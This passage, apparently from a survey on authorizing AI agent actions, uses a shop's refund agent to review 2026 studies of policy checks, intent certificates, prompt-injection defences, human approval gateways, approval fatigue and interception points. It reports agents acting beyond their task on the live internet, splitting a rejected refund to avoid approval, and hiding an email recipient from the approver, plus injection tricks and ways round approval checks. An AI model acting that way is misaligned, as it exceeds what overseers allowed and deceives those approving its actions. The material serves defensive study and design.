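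A later experiment, reported in *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), comes much closer to isolating the effect of the check. It replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models, with and without the check. The useful comparison is in the three middle tiers, where the rules allowed payments to only one or three recipients. Across 68,970 pairs of runs with the same model and the same attack, money went to a forbidden recipient 105 times without the check and never with it. More than 25,000 of all the checked runs in those tiers still included a successful payment, so the check was not blocking everything.

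On this evidence, the check prevented a failure that occurred in about 0.15 percent of unchecked runs, a far smaller effect than a fall from 74.6 percent to zero suggests. The failures were also clustered, with one contest session accounting for 67 of the 140 failures across paired and unpaired runs. Five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden recipient, but a shop choosing a model cannot tell in advance which attacks it will resist. Some successful attacks were simple. In one group, attackers typed a fake message from the tool that verifies recipients, stating that the payee had passed. This worked on seven models. It did not affect the check, because the check compared the actual recipient with the list and did not use the conversation.

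Over 99 percent of the payment requests in the replay's middle tiers named an allowed recipient, but Uchibeke did not judge whether those payments were justified. Every request also came from an attack, so the replay does not measure how often the check would refuse an honest customer.

### A lending limit inside and outside the model

The shop might put the limit in the prompt if models usually obey their instructions. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) tested this with a simulated lending desk that could lend up to 5,000 euros. A language model extracted the amount from each application and recommended approval or refusal. In one version of the agent, a separate program called a validator compared the extracted amount with the limit before any payment. The plain version paid whenever the model approved. Both versions used the same recorded model outputs, so chance variation in the model could not explain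 a difference between them.

Arslan wrote 50 applications, including 12 over the limit and 10 with prompt injections. Stating the limit in the prompt was enough for the model to refuse all 22, so neither version of the agent paid any of them.

Arslan then removed the sentence with the limit. Only that sentence had specified that amounts were in cents, and without it the model refused 11 ordinary applications because the figures seemed inconsistent. In another run, with the unit restored but not the limit, the model approved six loans above 5,000 euros. Three of them involved no attack, including one of 15,000 euros for solar panels. A fourth applicant got approval for 25,000 euros by claiming that the branch manager had already agreed. The plain agent paid all six loans, while the validator refused them.

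The refusals follow from the design, since the plain agent had no check on the amount. Arslan points out that the plain agent would have refused the same loans if it had included the validator's three-line rule. The figure of six is also not a reliable rate, because the experiment used one model and tried each application once. The experiment is more informative about where to keep a rule, because deleting one sentence from a prompt left the model free to approve loans over the limit, while the validator still enforced the limit.

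### When a rule checks the wrong facts

In another test, Arslan replaced the model's recommendation with automatic approval, using the amounts extracted in two of the earlier runs. The validator refused every loan with an extracted amount above 5,000 euros, 20 in the first set and 21 in the second. But it let through four applications in the first set and three in the second whose extracted amount did not match the text. In one, an embedded instruction had made the model record a request for 40,000 euros as 4,000, which the validator correctly found to be within the limit. When the model made its own recommendations, no payment of a wrong amount went through.

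The damage in that case was limited because the agent paid the same 4,000 euros that the validator had checked. Refunds work the same way, since the customer gets less if the model understates the amount. Other arguments don't limit the damage like this. The reason code `damaged` satisfies the passport's rule whether or not the coffee machine is broken, and an order number satisfies any rule that does not look up the order's owner.

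A decision point can reduce this problem by comparing the model's arguments with facts from another source. A sample Dogwood rule from AWS permits a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned within the past hour. The shop could permit refunds only on orders that its database had recently returned. However, the model also chooses what to look up, so an attacker who can make it refund a stranger's order can probably make it look up that order first. The lookup tool therefore has to return only the logged-in customer's orders.

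Some facts a rule needs aren't in any database. For example, the only evidence that the machine arrived broken is the customer's word, or perhaps a photo. If a model examines the photo, its assessment becomes another input to the rule.

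## Limiting permission to the task at hand

The shop's refund rule is a standing permission, so it applies in every chat, whatever the customer wants. Even when a customer only asks when a parcel will arrive, the agent could refund that customer's last order. The unneeded permission does no harm until the model makes a mistake or reads a planted instruction.

The UK AI Security Institute found that in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity test in 2026, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, attributes this to the agents having more access than their assigned task required, since they did not need to break out of the test environment.

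The shop can't narrow its standing rules without failing some customers, so several designs from 2026 keep those rules as an outer limit and add a narrower limit for each task.

### A certificate for one request

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what the user has just asked for. A server creates the certificate from the user's message, and the enforcement point applies it on top of the standing policy. "Intent" here means the request as written, not what the user privately wants.

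Suppose the customer writes, "The coffee machine in order 7731 arrived broken. Please refund the 450 dollars." A simplified certificate might contain:

```json
{
  "requestHash": "sha256:...",
  "subject": "support-agent, chat 5120",
  "intentClasses": ["read", "refund"],
  "resourceBounds": { "order": "7731" },
  "effectBounds": { "maxRefunds": 1, "maxAmount": 450 },
  "confidence": 0.93,
  "reviewMode": "allow",
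  "expiresAt": "2026-12-05T12:15:00Z"
}
```

The hash ties the certificate to that message, and the subject field prevents its use in another chat. Attachments, web pages, tool results and the model's own earlier replies can influence the model's plan, but they cannot add anything to the certificate.

Before the model chooses a tool, the enforcement point uses the certificate to shorten the list of tools that the model sees. For an agent *a* and a request *u*, the visible tools are:

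Visible(a, u) = { t : t ∈ Standing(a) and P(u, t) = 1 }

Standing(a) is the set of tools the standing policy gives the agent, and P(u, t) is 1 if the certificate covers tool *t*. An agent that normally has tools to look up orders, issue refunds, change addresses and send email now sees only the first two. For the customer with the late parcel, it would see only the order lookup.

A model can still call a visible tool with the wrong arguments, so each call needs a check of its own. For a certificate *C*, arguments *x* and a cautious estimate *e* of what the call would do, the rule is:

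Permitted(a, u, t, x) = Allow(a, t, x) ∧ Valid(C) ∧ Consistent(C, t, x, e)

The symbol ∧ means "and". Allow is the standing policy's answer. Valid requires that the certificate belong to this message and chat and be neither revoked nor expired. Consistent requires that the type of action, the order and the amount fall within the certificate's bounds.

| Proposed call | Standing policy | Certificate | Result |
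|---|---|---|---|
| Refund 450 dollars on order 7731 | Allows it | Covers it | Permitted |
| Refund 500 dollars on order 7731 | Allows it | Amount is over 450 | Refused |
| Refund 450 dollars on another of this customer's orders | Allows it | Wrong order | Refused |
| Change the address on order 7731 | Allows it | No such action; tool hidden | Refused |
| Refund 3,000 dollars, after a customer asks for that much | Denies it | Covers it | Refused |

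Before running a permitted call, the system may hold it as a draft, calculate its impact, or ask for confirmation. Zhu and Wang's design never immediately runs an action that is high-risk or based on a low-confidence certificate. The 450-dollar refund could go out without a person's involvement only if the shop classified small refunds as low-risk.

Some requests need more than one certificate. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user picks, the first certificate permits only reading. Once the user picks a record, the server issues a second certificate that permits deletion.

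When the researchers wrote the certificates themselves, the system hid about three quarters of the available tools on average. Across 74 synthetic attacks and ambiguous requests, it never showed the model an unjustified high-risk tool or accepted a call outside the request. This confirms that the enforcement works when the certificate is correct.

### What a tool's output may change

Requests often omit details the agent needs. If the customer writes "please refund the coffee machine", the agent has to get the price from the order database. The system must therefore let tool outputs influence later calls, even though those outputs can also contain planted instructions.

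Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as an authorization problem, a variant of the confused deputy. On this view, the damage depends more on what the agent can do at that moment than on how clever the injected text is. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. A check can refuse both the salary lookup and the email because neither is part of the task, without recognizing the invitation as an attack.

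*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes SARA, a check based on the distinction between supplying a value and granting authority.

1. SARA turns the user's request into a contract. This lists the permitted operations, what they may act on, and any values the user gave.
2. After each tool call, a separate model examines the output without seeing the user's request. It looks for text that urges an action, and records the tool, the argument and the value involved. It ignores an email address listed as contact information, but records the same address in "forward the report to this address".
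3. Once any output has urged an action, SARA reviews every later call with outside effects until the task ends. Most lookups skip this review, and SARA labels their results `DATA_ONLY`. Such a result can fill in a file name or an order number, but it cannot establish a new recipient, permission or amount.
4. A call under review runs only if it passes three tests. The operation must fall within the contract, the facts it depends on must come from earlier permitted calls that succeeded, and each argument must have an acceptable source. That source can be the user, the earlier calls or a harmless default.

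Suppose the refund tool also takes the number of the account to pay. The customer requests a refund, and the order lookup returns the price, 450 dollars, which fills in the amount. The same order has a delivery note that reads "refunds for this order go to account 5512". SARA records 5512 as a value that outside text proposed. The model may then look up the account, and the bank's reply will include 5512, so the number now appears in an ordinary tool result. A rule called No-History-Promotion prevents this second appearance from counting as support. SARA blocks payment to account 5512 unless the customer named it.

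SARA's developers tested it on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. AgentDyn's tasks depend more on information that the agent finds along the way. Each model faced 8,730 attacks across the two collections.

| Model and test | Attacks that succeeded, without → with SARA | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with SARA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 15.79% → 0.06% | 72.46% → 66.67% |
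| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 16.07% → 0.17% | 65.01% → 56.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 33.28% → 0.62% | 87.68% → 81.16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 30.91% → 0.63% | 78.96% → 67.14% |

The paper gives no separate rate of false refusals. The nearest measure is the drop in ordinary tasks completed without an attack, which was 5.8 to 11.8 percentage points. This drop may miss wrong refusals that the agent worked around, and it may include failures with other causes. When the developers stopped SARA from refusing calls because of their arguments, GPT-4o-mini completed 2.5 to 3 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks, but attack success rose to about 2.5 percent on AgentDojo and 2.7 percent on AgentDyn. Some tasks therefore probably failed because SARA refused legitimate calls whose arguments it could not trace.

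CaMeL, a stricter design than SARA, fixes the agent's plan before it reads untrusted data. In the same tests, it held attack success between 0.11 and 0.28 percent, but its completion rate for ordinary tasks was 16 to 40 percentage points below an unprotected agent's, a larger drop than SARA's. SARA is more flexible, but it roughly doubled the amount of text that the models had to process.

The attacks used four standard wordings, none of them written to defeat SARA. An attacker who knew the design would try to phrase an instruction so that the examining model did not detect it. If that worked on every output in a task, the full review would never start.

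### When the agent sets its own goals

In a long job, the agent breaks the work into subgoals, changes its plan when something fails, and may hand parts to other agents. Even if it uses only permitted tools, it can end up doing something nobody approved.

Suppose Dana lets the agent compensate the customer with either a refund or a replacement machine, but not both. The agent orders a replacement, learns that delivery will take three weeks, and sets a new subgoal of refunding the customer to make up for the delay. A rule that checks only the current call cannot distinguish this refund from a permitted one.

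Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, check a subgoal before the agent can act on it. The person in charge first approves a root task contract. It specifies the permitted sequences of actions, the situations that must never arise, the resources the agent may use, any outstanding obligations, and the condition for finishing. For each new subgoal, the agent has to submit a structured list of the action sequences that could follow. The central test is:

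K_new ⊆ K_parent ∩ K_root

K_new contains every sequence that could follow under the new subgoal. K_parent contains the sequences that the goal above it still permits, and K_root contains the sequences that the contract still permits given what the agent has already done. Once the agent has ordered a replacement, no sequence in K_root includes a refund, so the new subgoal fails the check. The check has four possible outcomes.

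| Outcome | When the checker returns it | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| `ALLOW` | It has established that the subgoal stays within the contract | The agent plans to tell the customer the new delivery date, as the contract permits |
| `DENY` | It has found a violation | The agent plans a refund on top of the replacement |
| `INDETERMINATE` | It cannot settle the question, for example because a trusted fact is missing | The stock system doesn't respond, so nobody can tell whether the replacement has gone out |
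| `REAUTHORIZE` | The policy or a relevant fact has changed since the last approval | The shop lowers its refund limit during the task |

Only `ALLOW` lets the agent proceed with the subgoal. After `REAUTHORIZE`, the task stops until the plan passes a new check against current rules and facts. The system checks each outside action again just before it runs, because something may have changed since the system approved the subgoal.

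Zhu and Wang built 48 pairs of cases, each with one plan that stayed within its contract and one that drifted outside it. The checker let all 48 compliant plans finish. It denied 43 of the drifted plans and returned `REAUTHORIZE` for the other five. A plain list of permitted actions let 33 of the 48 drifted plans reach a forbidden situation. A stronger alternative, which examined whole sequences, prevented all of those situations but still let 11 drifted plans through. Ten of those 11 used resources outside the task or relied on an out-of-date approval. The checker returned `INDETERMINATE` only in separate tests, where inputs were incomplete or too large.

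The researchers wrote the cases themselves, and no language model did the planning. The results show that the checker enforces its contracts, but not how often real agents drift or how many useful plans it would block. Someone also has to write each contract, because the checker accepts no authority from free text. Writing one is manageable for a choice between a refund and a replacement, but much harder for a job whose steps nobody can foresee.

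### Ten refunds of 450 dollars

A rule that limits each refund to 500 dollars still allows ten refunds of 450 dollars, which together cost the shop 4,500 dollars. If all ten are for the same order, an intent certificate that expires once the first refund is complete can stop the rest. Zhu and Wang recommend such an expiry, but the certificates in their prototype expire only after a set time. If the refunds are for ten orders in ten chats, each has its own valid certificate, so this expiry doesn't stop them.

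The shop therefore needs a limit that covers many tasks. A new refund *x* is allowed only if S + x ≤ B, where *S* is the total already refunded in some period and *B* is the budget for that period. With a budget of 2,000 dollars per customer per day, four refunds of 450 dollars bring the total to 1,800. A fifth would bring it to 2,250, so the decision point refuses it.

The formula does not specify whose refunds to count. An attacker can get around a per-customer limit by opening more accounts, while a limit on the agent's total refunds could block honest customers on a busy day. *S* must also include refunds that the system has approved but not yet paid, as the earlier example of three transfers showed.

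A refund budget is an easy limit on combined use because the shop can add up dollars. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of security mechanism against seven requirements, and limits on combined use were the only requirement for which no family rated better than "partial". Their main concern is information. An assistant with permission to read a user's calendar, location, email and contacts may work out a relationship that none of those sources discloses alone. This is harder to limit than refunds because there is no comparable unit for how much an agent has learned.

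Database researchers have long known that a series of individually harmless queries can reveal a protected record. Their remedies, such as auditing queries or adding noise to the answers, suit statistical queries on a fixed dataset but not an agent that combines many kinds of text. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits cumulative use based on the original task. The refund budget isn't based on the task either, because someone chose 2,000 dollars for all customers and nothing in "sort out this complaint" implies that figure.

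### Relying on a model to set the limits

A language model may read the request and write the limits for an intent certificate or a SARA contract. This seems to return the decision about what to allow to the kind of component that the separate check was meant to constrain.

The formula for a permitted call answers part of this objection. It requires the standing policy to allow the call as well, so a certificate that is too broad cannot permit anything the policy denies. If the certificate is too narrow, a legitimate request fails or goes to a person. But this protection depends on the shop keeping its standing rules strict. If the shop raised the agent's limit to 2,000 dollars because it expected certificates to narrow it, a model's mistake could cost the shop the difference between the old limit and the new one.

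Such mistakes were common in Zhu and Wang's tests of three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. The models identified the type of action correctly in 73 to 85 percent of the 55 requests each was given, but the exact resources in only 18 to 58 percent. One model marked 86 percent of high-risk requests as safe to run immediately. The server-side policy would override those decisions.

The researchers then ran the whole system with these models. In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the system accepted 40 drafts that went beyond the request. In 24 of them, the model had proposed a larger amount than the user asked for, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to catch it. None of the 40 drafts took effect, but this is weak evidence for the certificates because the underlying system holds risky changes as drafts anyway. The system also completed none of its 108 legitimate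 trials outright. It produced a draft for review in 36 of them, and most of the rest failed because the model wrote a malformed call. Applying stricter rules to the recorded runs would have removed all 40 bad drafts but also cut the useful ones from 36 to 15.

Stronger models should extract limits more accurately, and some requests don't need a model. If the customer clicks "return this item" on the order page, the shop's software already has the order number and the price. In Zhu and Wang's synthetic tests, fixed rules combined with information from the product's workflow identified the right resources in 99 percent of 176 tasks. Those tasks came from a small set of templates, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would handle complaints in a customer's own words.

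Even with better extraction, customers could still lie to the shop to get refunds. Intent certificates and SARA both treat the user's message as the source of authority. That makes sense when an employee instructs a company's agent, but the shop's support agent takes requests from strangers. A certificate can prevent a delivery note from redirecting a refund, but a customer who lies about a broken machine still gets a certificate for the refund they requested.

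## Human approval of a specific action

No rule can establish whether the coffee machine arrived broken, but Dana might be able to by looking at the photo, reading the customer's earlier orders or phoning the customer. The shop's policy therefore returns "ask" for refunds above the agent's 500-dollar limit but within Dana's 2,000-dollar limit.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set two conditions for an approval to protect anything. An attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. They built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up) to meet both conditions and compared other designs with it.

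### From a suspended call to a single refund

Suppose the machine cost 900 dollars. With a gateway like ASU, the refund would go through these steps.

1. The agent proposes the refund and the policy returns "ask". The gateway suspends the call and stores it in a canonical form, so that the same call always gives the same string of bytes. It computes a hash of that string. The agent receives only a reference number.
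2. Dana opens the approval page on her phone. It lists the tool, the order, the amount and every other argument, all taken from the stored call.
3. Dana approves with a passkey, a secret key that her phone holds. The phone signs a value computed from the hash of the call, the reference number and a random number that the gateway never reuses.
4. The gateway verifies the signature and stores Dana's answer. If she rejects the refund or the request expires first, the call never runs.
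5. The agent retries with the reference number. The gateway checks that the approval is still valid and unused, marks it as used, and runs the stored call. If the agent sends different arguments this time, their hash does not match and the gateway refuses.

The shop has to check the approval and mark it as used in one operation, or two simultaneous retries could both pay the customer. It should also evaluate its policy again in step 5, because a colleague may have refunded the order while the request was waiting.

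Dana's phone matters because the agent cannot write to it. Many products instead ask for a "yes" in the agent's own chat, where anyone who can post can answer. Kodathala and colleagues cite a red-team study in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner.

### An approval for 100 that released 1,000,000

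Janus, the system from the lending test, writes each decision to a signed log before the action may run. While designing that test, Arslan found that Janus tied a person's approval to an attempt at a step rather than to what the agent had proposed. An agent could propose a payment of 100, wait for Janus to request approval, and change the amount before the person answered. In Arslan's trial, the approver answered "ok for 100" and Janus treated this as approval for 1,000,000.

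Janus kept the proposal only in memory. If Janus restarted before the person answered, the approval applied to whatever the agent proposed next, even if the agent had not changed its proposal while the question was open.

Janus had passed its own audit, which recalculated each decision from the facts recorded with it. The question about 100 and its answer were both valid, and the decision to allow 1,000,000 was consistent with an approval being on file. An auditor could find the fault only by comparing the amount in the question with the amount in the action.

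Arslan's first fix made Janus store the original proposal with the question and reject any later decision on that attempt if it was about different facts, even after a restart. Further review found five ways around the fix. In one, Janus accepted an answer that someone had recorded before it asked anything. A second change closed all five. Later, an outside reviewer got an agent to answer, in its own name, a question meant for a person. Janus accepted such answers until Arslan changed the rules again.

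An approval should be tied to a hash of the action and all its arguments. If the amount then changes from 100 to 1,000,000, the hash changes and the approval no longer matches. An approval tied only to an attempt, session or tool number would still match, because that number stays the same. Arslan quotes a similar rule in European payment law, under which any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the payer's authentication code.

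A hash detects changes only to the values written in the call. If the refund goes to "the customer's default account", someone can change that account after Dana approves and the hash will still match. The gateway should look up the account number and include it in the call before computing the hash.

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent frameworks and protocols, some of which offer more than one way to ask for approval. They could test eight approval mechanisms for this kind of substitution. Three resisted it and one resisted it in part. In the other four, another program or user could change the action after it was approved. Five mechanisms also let an action run twice on one approval if someone restored an earlier saved state.

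### Approved actions that never ran and rejected ones that did

Tying an approval to the right action only helps if the software enforces the decision. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether approved actions ran and rejected ones did not. They checked the resulting business records rather than relying on the agent's account of its work.

In one test, GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 each handled 100 simulated retail cases, such as cancelling an order or correcting an address. Each case ran once with an approval and once with a rejection. None of the 300 rejected actions took effect, and the models completed 293 of the 300 approved cases. Some of the seven failures were clear mistakes, such as requesting confirmation of a cancellation that the user had already approved. In another, the model found a price difference and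 requested new consent, which is reasonable.

The software around the models did worse.

| Software | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | A person approves two cancellations in one combined reply | One of the two never ran, in all three tasks with each model |
| CrewAI | A workflow pauses for approval and then resumes | 336 of 672 approved actions never ran; all 672 rejected actions stayed blocked |
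| Agno | A person approves a transfer on condition that a reserve remains, and another payment then uses up the reserve | The transfer ran anyway, in all four runs with each model |
| n8n | A person rejects an action in one of 59 public workflows | The action ran anyway in four workflows |

n8n is a tool for building automated workflows from ready-made steps. In three of the four failures, the workflow never tested the answer. It went on to send a customer a reply, queue a video for production or publish a social media post, whichever button the person had pressed. The fourth workflow did follow its rejection path, but a step on that path set the status to "Approved". All four contained an approval step, so an inspection that only looked for one would have passed them.

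Deng and colleagues chose workflows whose approval paths they could interpret and designed many of their other cases to be risky, so the results show how approvals fail but don't measure how often. The shop can run the same test on its own system with a mock payment service, by approving a 900-dollar refund in one run, rejecting it in another, and checking which runs issued the payment.

A rejection can also be too narrow. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that looked for another way to reach the same goal after a refusal, which felt like overreach when the person had objected to the goal itself. If Dana rejects the 900-dollar refund, the agent might propose two 450-dollar refunds, which need no approval. Her rejection should therefore block every refund on that order until she reopens it, even though her approval would cover only the exact call.

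### What the approver sees

An early version of Janus asked validator programs to approve payments without sending them the amount. Both validators in its sample application approved everything because, as Arslan notes, they had nothing to check.

A more common fault is that the agent writes the text that the approver reads. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models as approvers, because some products now send approval requests to a model instead of a person. In one case, a user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent added a hidden copy to an outside address and left it out of its description. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, but refused it when they saw a card that the gateway had generated from the tool call itself, with both recipients in the title.

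Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30 percent when judging from the agent's description and 98 percent when judging from the card. With the card, they also refused 16 percent of harmless requests, up from none. In most of those refusals, the models objected to dummy text that the researchers had used in place of real messages. Without those refusals, the figure would have been about 2 percent. No people took part, so the test provides little evidence of how closely Dana would read the card.

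Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, and half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent filled a harmlessly named file with raw invoice rows, then several steps later asked to send that file to the auditor.

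| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Arranging them around the consequence helped further, but with so few volunteers, that gain could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions.

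### Approval fatigue

Those volunteers had no other task, and half of what they reviewed was unsafe. At work, approval requests interrupt other tasks and are nearly always for harmless actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone does not prove that users are careless. A controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence of carelessness. Partway through a coding session, one ordinary request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about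 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with that check. The testers had no projects of their own at risk. The experiment included only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check blocks safe ones. Still, the drop from 17 to 5 percent among the human testers doesn't depend on how well the check performs.

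Reviewers of finished code show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22 percent. The code changes did not get smaller, and the approval rate for code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period.

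Some users stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports, and in 80 of them the agent had acted under automatic approval. Users who turn on automatic approval may still watch what the agent does. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code turn it on more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works for a long coding job, but an agent may complete a refund before anyone can react.

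An attacker can also cause fatigue by making the agent send request after request until someone approves one. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on repeated requests in any of the seven mechanisms where they could test for one. ASU limits them, but a simulated approver still gave in 45 to 60 percent of the time.

### Approving every call or only some

Many companies already require fewer human approvals for AI actions. The security company Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Seventy percent said AI was now acting without sign-off in cases where a person would have had to approve a year earlier (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*).

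The 70 percent figure means that these organisations have dropped approval for only some actions. Only 29 percent were comfortable with AI deploying code changes unsupervised, and 26 percent with it granting or revoking access. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a consistent figure from October, that 77 percent of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval. Illumio sells products that restrict what systems can reach, so it benefits if companies worry about AI acting unsupervised.

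The best evidence for asking the user about every action comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or rejected each action. Others first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower.

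The rules failed mainly because they left most decisions to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the unwanted actions when asked. So fewer requests did not make people more careful. However, 18 requests are too few to produce the fatigue that Anthropic saw after 50.

For a rough comparison in longer sessions, based on Anthropic's figures, suppose Dana would stop 5 percent of bad calls if she had to approve every call, and 17 percent if she saw few enough requests to stay attentive. Asking her only about selected calls would then stop more bad calls as long as the selection included at least 30 percent of the bad calls (0.05 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 0.29). Selecting calls by amount or new payee could plausibly do that, although an attacker who knows the amount threshold will stay below it. Both rates are so low that the shop should not rely on Dana to catch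 anything a fixed rule could refuse.

An agent can ask for approval less often in several ways, which carry different risks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that running commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do little damage, cut approval requests by 84 percent. This works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. A user can also approve a whole plan instead of each step. An "always allow" button is the riskiest option, because each click permanently widens what the agent may do and nobody reviews the accumulated permissions.

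Selective approval also saves the shop time. If the shop handles 200 refunds a day and Dana spends 33 seconds on each, as the volunteers with the best display did, she spends almost two hours a day approving refunds. If she reviews only refunds over 500 dollars, and there are ten of those a day, she spends less than six minutes and has time to phone a customer. The other 190 refunds then depend entirely on the shop's rules and on the enforcement point applying them to every call.

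## Where the check sits and which actions it covers

An enforcement point can apply the refund rule only to calls that reach it. The shop could put one in at least six places between the model and the payment service, and each gives a different view of what the agent is doing.

### Six places to intercept a call

| Place | What it sees | What it cannot see | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
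| Hook in the agent framework | The tool, its arguments, the conversation and earlier steps | What a tool does once it starts | Anyone who can edit the agent's settings, including the agent if it can write to them |
| Client library that the tool's code calls | The exact argument values | Code that doesn't call the library | The tool's developer |
| Tool gateway | Requests to the tool servers behind it, with their arguments and tokens | Tools built into the agent program or connected directly | The gateway's administrators |
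| Outbound network proxy | Destinations, and contents if it can decrypt them | Local files and programs | Network administrators |
| Operating system | Files, programs and connections, including those of scripts | The customer, the order and the purpose | The machine's administrator |
| The tool's own service | The real order, balance and payment | Usually the task, and often the person behind the agent | The service's owner |

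According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the model has more information about the task than a check close to the resource, but is easier to bypass. For example, a hook close to the model can refuse a refund because the customer asked only about a parcel. The payment service has no access to the chat, but its records show whether someone has already refunded the order.

Hooks are easy to add where a framework supports them. Uchibeke lists hook points in Claude Code, Cursor, LangChain and CrewAI, all of which hold the call until the policy decision comes back. Microsoft points out that the Model Context Protocol has no such step. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit adds one with a gateway between the client and the tool servers.

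A gateway controls only the tools connected through it, but many agent programs also have built-in tools for running commands or editing files. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes three ways to address this problem. A script can scan the agent's configuration and report an error if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's. The organization can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Or the gateway can hold all the passwords and keys and add them to a call only after authorizing it.

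Keeping the credentials in the gateway is the strongest of these measures, because an agent that found another route to the payment service would still have no credential the service accepts. But keeping them there doesn't help with actions that need no credential, such as deleting a file on the agent's own machine.

### Actions that never become tool calls

Suppose the shop lets another agent write and run short programs to prepare sales reports. The hook receives one call, a request to run `report.py`. If that program deletes old order files, the deletions do not pass through the hook.

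Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, moved the check into the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files, start other programs or use the network. They tested 38 rules from real software projects, such as running the tests before committing a change. ActPlane detected 77 percent of 114 violations, compared with 34 to 40 percent for three controls that checked tool calls. Those three detected almost nothing when a harmless-looking command hid the forbidden action. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of 76 compliant runs, nearly always because a model had translated a written rule too broadly.

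*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) identifies 15 paths from a model's decision to an effect and works out which ones a check in each position should cover. The table groups the paths and compares three positions. "Blocked" means the network setup stops the action without consulting the policy.

| Paths | Hook in the agent program | Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | Kernel |
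|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that works only in the agent program's memory (1) | Checked | Missed | Missed |
| A program that the agent starts and waits for (1) | Checked | Missed | Checked |
| Calls to tool servers over the web, pipes or other local channels (3) | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| A direct network connection (1) | Missed | Blocked | Checked |
| Delegation to another agent (1) | Depends on setup | Depends on setup | Checked |
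| A tool that calls another tool server, effects of model output without a tool call, and protocol requests other than tool calls (3) | Missed | Depends on setup | Checked |
| Direct file or network operations by a built-in tool, local go-betweens, background programs, and requests from a tool server back to the agent (4) | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| Work handed to a scheduler (1) | Missed | Missed | Depends on setup |

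The kernel covers the most paths but has the least information about each. It can detect a connection to the payment service but not the 450-dollar refund the agent is requesting, so it cannot apply the 500-dollar limit.

To test these predictions, Toyoda and colleagues ran the same 15 actions in eight layouts. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, accessed credentials or used the network directly. A script supplied the actions in place of a model, so every run was the same. A separate kernel sensor recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with the control's. An action had bypassed the check if it took effect without a decision from the control.

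| Layout | Tool calls checked (of 7) | Other actions (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| No control | None | None checked |
| Gateway | Only those sent over the web | None checked |
| Gateway, with direct network access blocked | Only those sent over the web | 2 blocked |
| The same, with all tool servers behind the gateway | 7 | 2 blocked |
| The agent program's own permission check | 7 | None checked |
| The agent program's own permission check and a gateway | 7 | None checked |
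| Policy engine inside the agent program | 7 | None checked |
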